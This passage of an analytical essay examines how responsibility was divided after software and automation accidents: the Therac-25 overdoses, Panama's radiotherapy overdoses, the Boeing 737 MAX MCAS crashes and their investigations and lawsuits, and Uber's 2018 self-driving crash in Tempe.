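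3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom, all within those eight seconds.
4. The routine should have looked for edits throughout the eight seconds. But it looked only while a certain flag was on, and the programmer had mistakenly switched the flag off after the first magnet. It missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
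5. A separate routine did pick up the change and turned the turntable to the electron position.

The software did not compare the beam settings with the turntable's position. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready", and the operator switched on the strong beam with no target or filter in its path.

The 1987 Yakima overdose had a different cause, a one-byte variable that overflowed. Before each treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. The software checked the turntable only when the variable was not zero. The programmer had the routine add one to the variable on every pass rather than set it to a fixed nonzero number. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, with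 the turntable still in the mirror position, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL fixed the bug by setting the variable to a fixed number.

Bugs like these are common, and neither had to be lethal. AECL's earlier Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew whenever new students began practising on the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' odd ways of editing prescriptions. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these hardware safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy.

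The programmer made the mistakes, but AECL shares the fault because it chose a design in which one mistake could kill somebody. That choice would have been just as bad if a different bug had caused the first death.

### What the operators and hospitals knew

Operators had learned to ignore the machine's error messages. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Some messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual did not explain them. After a minor fault, the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P", up to five times in a row. One operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

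In March 1986 the operator in Tyler saw "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. The true dose was so large that it overwhelmed the sensors, which registered almost nothing. She pressed "P" to proceed. In the shielded treatment room, the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. The hospital also bears some responsibility, because a working intercom might have spared him the second burst.

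Hospitals often asked AECL good questions. Shortly after the Marietta overdose, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued in November 1985. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had not heard of the injury until it received a lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had posed "some rather odd questions".

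After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a switch on the turntable, though it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, while admitting to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn a few months later, the staff ruled out the machine partly because of AECL's claimed improvement. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

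AECL's engineers gave the Tyler hospital the same assurance after the March overdose and suggested an electrical fault. An outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. On April 11 the same operator, making the same correction, gave another patient a fatal dose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked through the operator's keystrokes with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They had to type fast, as an experienced operator would. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce the malfunction the next day until Hager explained this.

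### What the regulators did

In November 1985 Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to stop operators from simply resuming treatment after a dose-rate fault. AECL responded by cutting the permitted retries from five to three. The bureau, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic and the clinic's lawyer all asked for an independent sensor to verify the turntable's position. AECL did not install one at the time, though it would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose.

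The FDA had cleared the Therac-25 for sale through a shorter procedure for devices similar to existing ones. It first heard about the Tyler overdoses from the Texas health department. AECL then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts, but didn't describe the defect or the danger. The FDA rejected the letter as inadequate, declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a corrective plan.

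Hospitals kept treating patients while AECL and the FDA argued over drafts of the plan. The second Yakima patient received his overdose during this period, and an AECL manager conceded that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented it. The US and Canadian authorities did not have AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine until February 1987. The final plan, from July 1987, included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

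### What the settlements left unknown

The Marietta patient sued both AECL and the hospital. That suit and the one over the 1987 Yakima death both ended in settlements. Leveson and Turner report no trial, verdict or public division of fault among AECL, the hospitals and the regulators.

Litigation brought out information that nobody had volunteered. Much of the detail about Tyler comes from the operator's sworn testimony. AECL's quality manager testified that two clinics had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode in 1985, and that AECL had believed it was fixed. In one suit, the lawyers also wanted to question the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986, but the case settled before they could. None of the AECL employees they did question could describe the programmer's education or experience.

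A settlement can be good for a victim, who gets money sooner and avoids the risk of losing. But it ends the parties' power to compel testimony and leaves no ruling for others to learn from. No court decided whether a careful manufacturer could replace hardware interlocks with software, so other manufacturers didn't learn what standard a court would hold them to. They also couldn't see how much falling short of it would cost them. In theory, the negligence rule works because firms know what due care is, but they can't learn that from cases that settle privately.

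The settlements probably didn't cause the later overdoses. AECL was denying that it knew of other accidents within months of the first lawsuit, and it had no effective system for following up injury reports. Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents to the FDA or the manufacturer. Congress imposed one in 1990, after government auditors estimated that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. A reporting duty is a better remedy for secrecy than more trials because it applies before anybody sues.

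### Panama: a shortcut that the software accepted

Fourteen years later, overdoses at Panama's National Oncology Institute led to a much more open investigation and much harsher consequences for hospital staff. The software, again conventional, came from Multidata, a St. Louis company. It calculated how long to treat each patient but did not control the radiation machine. Physicists copied the result into the patient's chart.

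Doctors protect healthy tissue by placing metal blocks in the beam, and the program allowed for up to four. When an oncologist wanted five, the physicists first entered only four, which made the doses a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found they could enter all the blocks as one shape by tracing one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges. The program calculated an essentially correct treatment time if they traced the loops in opposite directions, but roughly doubled it if they traced both in the same direction. It drew the same diagram of the blocks either way.

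The institute used the faulty method on 28 patients. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts in May 2001 at the government's request. By then eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications.

The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) expressly leaves aside legal and other responsibility, but it documents failures by several parties:

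- The physicists changed the procedure without writing it down, testing it or asking Multidata. They double-checked the copying of numbers into charts, but not the computer's calculation. When oncologists reported unusually prolonged diarrhoea in November 2000, the physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong.
- The hospital had no quality checks for treatment planning. It ran its one external-beam machine from six in the morning until nine at night, often with no oncologist present in the evening.
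- Multidata's program accepted the bad entry without a warning. The manual didn't explain precisely how to trace blocks, and stated that the direction of tracing made no difference. It did tell users to verify every result independently.
- The regulator had asked the hospital for its quality procedures since 1997 and had still not authorised the radiotherapy department, which went on treating patients.

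The team found that the radiation machine had worked properly. Information spread much faster than it had with the Therac-25. The IAEA alerted governments in May 2001, before its team had reported, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) passed the warning on to American hospitals before the details were known.

### Convictions in Panama, and no ruling on the software

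According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Chandler v. Multidata Systems International Corp* (2005), one oncologist and all three physicists lost their licences for life, and a Panamanian court convicted two of the physicists of negligent homicide. Prosecutors in Panama, like those who later charged the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe, pursued the people closest to the machine.

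The case against the physicists was strong. An expert for the defendants in Missouri testified that a manual check of about ten minutes would have caught the error. Treatment times of 60 to 90 seconds, instead of the usual 35 to 50, were another clue. The same expert said that a computer can't give the right answer if people enter the wrong data. That is true, but it understates Multidata's responsibility, because a program can refuse data that it can't process correctly, or at least warn the user.

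Whether a manual check or a software warning would have taken less work depends on how many hospitals are counted. The institute gave radiotherapy to about 1,100 patients a year, so checking every plan by hand would have taken some 180 hours annually. Multidata could have added a warning once for every customer. Either precaution would have stopped this accident, but it seems reasonable to expect both, because a manual check also catches typing errors and a warning also protects patients at hospitals that skip the check.

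No American court decided that question. In October 2001, 112 patients and relatives sued Multidata and the companies behind the radiation machine in Missouri. The machine came from the successor to AECL's medical division. The trial court dismissed the case in 2004 because it considered Panama a more suitable place to hear it, and the Missouri Court of Appeals agreed. The plaintiffs tried again in Missouri and then in Texas. In *Johnston v. Multidata Systems International Corp* (2008), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the companies had too little connection with Texas for courts there to hear the case. The court's summary of the IAEA's findings lists the hospital staff's failures but not the missing warning or the unclear manual.

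Panama's courts were also unwilling to hear the case. Saint Dahl reports in *Preemptive Jurisdiction Trumps Forum Non Conveniens in Panama* that an appeal court there held in March 2009 that it had no jurisdiction over the suit sent from Missouri. Ratner, in *Panamanian Conflict Rules Trump*, describes a further ruling by Panama's Supreme Court in August 2010, nearly nine years after the first suit.

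The convictions gave hospital physicists a strong reason to check their computers' calculations. They may also have discouraged physicists from reporting errors, since the institute's own physicists were the ones who finally found and reported this one. The American lawsuits put much less pressure on software makers to improve their products, because they ended in rulings about where to sue, not about whether Multidata should have built in a warning.

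## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: several inquiries into the same failure

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner received far more official attention than the radiation overdoses. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, bad readings from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators from four countries studied the crashes, American prosecutors charged Boeing, and two juries awarded damages, but no court has decided how much of the fault belonged to Boeing, the airlines, the pilots or the regulator.

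### How MCAS worked

MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. It followed fixed rules and did what Boeing had specified. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing needed MCAS to meet a rule that the controls must not become lighter as a plane approaches a stall, and to make the MAX feel so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

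The MCAS software worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing at first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer further at low speeds. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations could push it all the way.

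The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Pilots could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed the system so that this didn't work while MCAS was operating.

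Boeing could rely on one sensor because it rated an unwanted activation as a "major" failure, a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rules allow a major failure as often as once in 100,000 flight hours and don't require the most detailed failure analyses. A hazardous failure has to be rarer than once in 10 million hours, which usually means using two sensors. Boeing misjudged what would happen when a sensor failed, though the sensors were very reliable. In 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, it counted 25 stall warnings around takeoff, mostly from sensor failures, or about one in every 10 million hours.

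The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed they would respond within three seconds and then trim away the extra force on the column. Its simulator tests of unwanted activation went only to the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each one completely. On Lion Air 610 and on the same plane's previous flight, the captains did respond to the first activation within about three seconds, as Boeing had assumed, but they did so by pulling on the column in reaction to the force they felt, and they didn't consistently trim that force away.

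### What pilots and the FAA did not know

In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s. It argued that the software ran in the background and that existing procedures would deal with a failure. The FAA agreed, so the Lion Air pilots had never heard of the system that was pushing their plane down.

The FAA also lacked information. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher limit and updated one description of the system, but did not update the stabilizer's formal safety assessment. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Boeing later accepted responsibility for two of its employees intentionally misleading the FAA about changes to MCAS.

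Every MAX was also supposed to have an alert for when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing reviewed the error soon after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next display update.

### Lion Air 610: nine contributing factors

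The day before the crash, an engineer in Bali replaced the plane's left sensor. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had refurbished the replacement and most likely miscalibrated it. It read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times over three minutes and 40 seconds before the captain used two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped him and warned that the plane was diving. The crew then flew on to Jakarta with a continuous stall warning. In the maintenance log, the captain reported other warnings but not the stall warning or the trim problem. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the air-pressure system that feeds the speed and altitude displays, and released the plane.

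The captain on the next morning's flight kept control for a while by trimming the nose up after each activation. He then handed the controls to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US design rules allow.

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order and said the order did not show their importance. The list does not name the companies involved, but KNKT's other findings show who was responsible for what.

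| Party | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Boeing | 1. Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond<br>2. The judgement, based on them, that one sensor was acceptable<br>3. A design that relied on one sensor<br>4. No guidance on MCAS in manuals or training<br>5. A sensor-disagreement alert that did not work |
| FAA | No separate factor, but it accepted Boeing's assumptions and the omission of MCAS from the manual, and missed the faulty alert |
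| Xtra Aerospace | 6. A miscalibrated sensor, which it failed to detect |
| Airline maintenance | 7. No evidence that the engineer tested the new sensor properly |
| Previous day's crew | 8. A log entry that left out the stall warning and the trim problem |
| Accident crew | 9. Failure to manage the alerts, the repeated activations and calls from air traffic control, with weaknesses that had already appeared in training |

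According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine factors had been missing. KNKT's own definition is looser and counts anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Neither definition can be turned into percentages of blame. Boeing is responsible for five of the nine factors, but two of those are almost the same, and KNKT could just as easily have split the crew's factor into three.

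It is better to compare the parties by what each could have done and how much effort and money it would have taken. Boeing's later redesign makes MCAS compare the two sensors and stay off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so this software change alone would have prevented both crashes. Without it, safety depended on every repair shop, mechanic and crew getting things right. A developer that relies on human operators as its backup should at least test whether ordinary operators can do the job and tell them they are expected to do it.

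KNKT had reasons to go easy on Lion Air, its maintenance company and its regulator, since all of them were Indonesian, like KNKT itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* reports that Lion Air and Indonesian regulators had complained before KNKT published its report that they were being blamed too much. KNKT still criticised Lion Air's pilots, mechanics and training, which makes its criticism of Boeing more convincing.

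The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day KNKT released its findings. Xtra disagreed with the FAA and said that losing the certificate did not mean it had caused the accident. KNKT noted that a local FAA office had accepted Xtra's test equipment even though the shop had no written instructions for using it.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302: a dispute over the crew

Ethiopia's final report was much narrower. Its probable cause, as quoted by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a bad sensor reading, with no mention of the crew or the airline. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS early, according to Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX crash* (2022).

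In an unusual step, the NTSB (2022) published its comments on its own website because Ethiopia had left them out of its report. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a central role, but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of trim and management of thrust. It also wanted the airline's failure to prepare its pilots listed as a contributing factor. The BEA, France's investigation agency, also found that pilot error had contributed, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

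All three agencies had national interests to consider. The Ethiopian investigators answered to the transport ministry of the government that owns Ethiopian Airlines, which was also one of their technical advisers. The NTSB is independent, but it represented the country that designed, built and certified the plane, and Boeing advised it. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and had the least to gain from excusing Boeing. The French agency's agreement with the NTSB therefore counts for more than the NTSB's view alone.

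The best evidence is the flight data in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The stabilizer's position is in trim units, and a lower number means the nose is trimmed further down.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading goes wrong just after takeoff and soon jumps to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor shows about 15. A stall warning starts |
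| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS runs for nine seconds and moves the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain trims it back only to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again. The captain trims for nine seconds, and the stabilizer ends at 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew switches off the electric trim |
| 05:41:47 | The first officer tries to trim with the hand wheel and can't |
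| 05:43:11 | The electric trim is on again |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates again and moves the stabilizer to 1 unit |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop |

The crew did well to switch off the electric trim 38 seconds after MCAS first activated; the Lion Air crew that survived took three minutes and 40 seconds. But the stabilizer was still far out of position when they switched it off. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots, though only in a note to the procedure, that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching it off. The crew also left the engines near takeoff power, and the plane exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. Higher speed puts more load on the stabilizer, which makes the hand wheel harder to turn.

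The NTSB was right that the crew's handling contributed to the crash, but the bad sensor helps explain their mistakes. The captain's display showed a speed that was too low and marked it as dangerous, and the column was shaking to warn of a stall. Both were reasons not to reduce power. The automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands, and no explicit alert told the pilots. The NTSB (2019) had itself urged the FAA to reconsider how designers account for multiple alerts when they make assumptions about pilots, which is a good reason not to judge this crew too harshly.

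Ordinary crews could handle a failed angle-of-attack sensor until Boeing connected the sensor to the stabilizer. KNKT cites 27 stall warnings during or shortly after takeoff on 737s between 2001 and 2018, mostly on models without MCAS. The crews turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five, and the outcome of one is unknown. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design, but this record of similar failures suggests otherwise.

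The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults dating from the plane's production, which it thought had disabled the sensor's heater. The NTSB (2023) concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB's explanation fits the data better, because the reading went wrong about four seconds before the anti-ice warning came on, and a broken heater doesn't obviously explain why a vane would swing so far in under a second. Unlike a bird strike, an electrical fault from the factory would have added to Boeing's responsibility, but even a bird strike hardly excuses a design that could fail because a bird hit one sensor.

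On disclosure, the NTSB objected that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. This is a fair criticism of Ethiopian Airlines, which had time to train its pilots. But Boeing and the FAA had the same four months to act, and they kept the plane flying with the same software even though an earlier accident had disproved their assumptions about pilots.

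### The criminal case: a confession without a conviction

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted the conduct.

The charge concerned deception. No prosecutor argued that designing MCAS to rely on a single sensor was itself a crime, and KNKT found that using one sensor had met all certification requirements. The case therefore gave manufacturers a reason to be honest with regulators but little reason to add a second sensor.

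Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. Judge Reed O'Connor noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failures of Boeing's corporate culture. O'Connor added that the government's own case against Boeing supported that defence. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so it is not known whether this argument led to the acquittal.

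Later in 2022, O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead were legally crime victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court found that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them. This ruling comes closest to linking Boeing's conduct to the deaths, but the court did not have to consider anyone else's share of the blame.

In May 2024 the department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. The next deal, a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement of May 2025, did not require Boeing to plead guilty and let it choose its own compliance consultant.

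The government asked to dismiss the charge, and O'Connor reluctantly granted the request in November 2025. He wrote that the government's agreement with Boeing "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He also called the government's concern about losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. But under the case law, a judge can't refuse a dismissal just because the prosecutor has judged the public interest badly.

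On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit turned down the families' petitions. It ruled that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, which left nothing to challenge, and that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement. It also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Chiem (2026) reports in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* that the families asked the full court in April to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets corporate defendants exploit a loophole.

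Boeing's commercial losses were much larger than anything it owed the government. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and by October 2019 the grounding had already cost Boeing $9.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Losses like these are a strong reason to make safe planes, but they followed two crashes that drew worldwide attention, and a developer whose product does less visible harm can't expect losses on a similar scale.

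### The civil cases: Boeing accepts liability

When the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old passenger on the Ethiopian flight, first announced its lawsuit in 2019, it named Boeing, the FAA, Ethiopian Airlines and the sensor's maker, Rosemount Aerospace. A trial against all four could have divided fault among them, which the investigators were not allowed to do.

In November 2021 a stipulation, or formal agreement between the two sides of the lawsuit, made that unnecessary. Boeing admitted that it had produced a plane with an unsafe condition that was a cause of the deaths on flight 302, and accepted liability for compensatory damages, which cover what the victims and their families suffered. In return, the families who signed gave up punitive damages, which punish a defendant and can be far larger, and a public trial about how Boeing had designed MCAS and what its managers knew.

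Both sides had good reasons to sign. Boeing's lawyers could no longer reduce the families' compensation by using the arguments about pilot error that the NTSB and the French investigators would soon publish. Boeing avoided punitive damages and months of damaging testimony. The deal helps deterrence because Boeing pays the full compensatory damages, with nothing subtracted for anyone else's mistakes. But it also removed punitive damages, which might have made up for any harm Boeing never pays for.

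Juries therefore had only to decide amounts, unlike the jury in a Tesla Autopilot case that put percentages on fault. Yamat (2026), in *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*, reports the only two verdicts so far. In November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a consultant for the United Nations. In May 2026 another awarded Stumo's family $49.5 million:

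- $21 million for what she suffered aboard the plane
- $16.5 million for her family's loss of her companionship
- $12 million for their grief

Boeing has settled nearly all the other claims, mostly confidentially. The first Lion Air families to settle were due to receive at least $1.2 million for each person killed, according to a Reuters report carried by Malaysiakini. At that minimum, all 346 deaths would have cost Boeing about $415 million. At the amount awarded in the Stumo verdict, the total would be about $17 billion. The true figure is somewhere in between, but as with the Therac-25, other manufacturers cannot see it because the settlements are private.

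## The Uber crash in Tempe: a company faulted and an operator prosecuted

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber had installed its experimental driving system in a Volvo XC90 and was testing it on public roads. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Unlike the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes, she survived, and prosecutors charged only her.

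Uber's self-driving system, unlike MCAS, was AI. Uber had developed the system, integrated it into a Volvo and deployed the car on the road. Blame is therefore simpler to assign than in most AI accidents, because most of it has to fall on either Uber or its employee.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The car was traveling at 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact. Full braking could have stopped it in 2.1 seconds.

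| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
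| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after continuously classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

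Uber built in the delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. When a hazard called for harder braking than Uber normally allowed, the software held off for one second without alerting the operator. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

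Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At that limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. The bigger failure came in the four seconds before that, when the software repeatedly lost its record of which way she was moving.

### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

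A standard XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module could not resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Without any reaction from the driver, automatic braking avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before the moment of the actual impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the scenario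 on a test track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

The radar problem was real, but Uber could solve it. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands took priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. Uber simulated the crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the result is weak evidence of general safety, but it suggests that 2018 technology could have prevented this crash.

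Uber also knew about the hazard. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and they told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet the software could not account for a pedestrian intending to cross the road mid-block.

### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB named one probable cause, followed by two groups of contributing factors:

1. **Probable cause:** Vasquez failed to watch the road and supervise the car, because her own phone had kept her "visually distracted throughout the trip".
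2. **Contributing factors at Uber:** It had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".
3. **Further factors:** Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

The evidence against Vasquez is strong. A television show streamed on her account from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet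 on which operators noted unusual events, but its records showed no interaction at that point. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But the median also had a brick pattern that looked like a path to where she crossed. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

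### Does the ranking contradict the findings?

Putting Vasquez first is odd given the NTSB's own analysis. The report cites decades of research on automation complacency showing that people are bad at watching for a machine's failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk.

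The human-factors consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds the conclusion astonishing after such an analysis. Green argues that if a job normally produces inattention, the cause lies with whoever created the job, and that Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than Vasquez did. He suspects that safety agencies give the label "probable cause" to whatever happened last, which usually means the person at the controls. The NTSB's comments on the Ethiopian crash partly fit that pattern, since it wanted the probable cause to include the crew's errors as well as MCAS, though not to rank them above it.

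The television show makes Vasquez harder to defend. Complacency can explain why an operator's mind wanders after many uneventful laps, but it is a much weaker excuse for starting a show before the car has reached a public road. Uber had assigned her to watch the road, trained her for three weeks to do it, and banned phones. The car's reliability made it tempting to break that rule, but she still chose to break it.

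This is a good reason to blame Vasquez, but not to consider her more blameworthy than Uber. If she had left the phone at home and daydreamed instead, she would deserve much less blame. But the same crash could have happened, because Uber had no reliable means of catching either kind of inattention.

### Complacency as a design problem

Uber had once put two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. In autumn 2017 it merged the jobs, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away occasionally to make notes on a tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she looked away for longer.

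Each car also had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had no dedicated safety manager to examine what the 18 cases meant.

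After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The second operator was expensive, but before the crash Uber could have reviewed a sample of recordings from cameras it already owned at very little cost.

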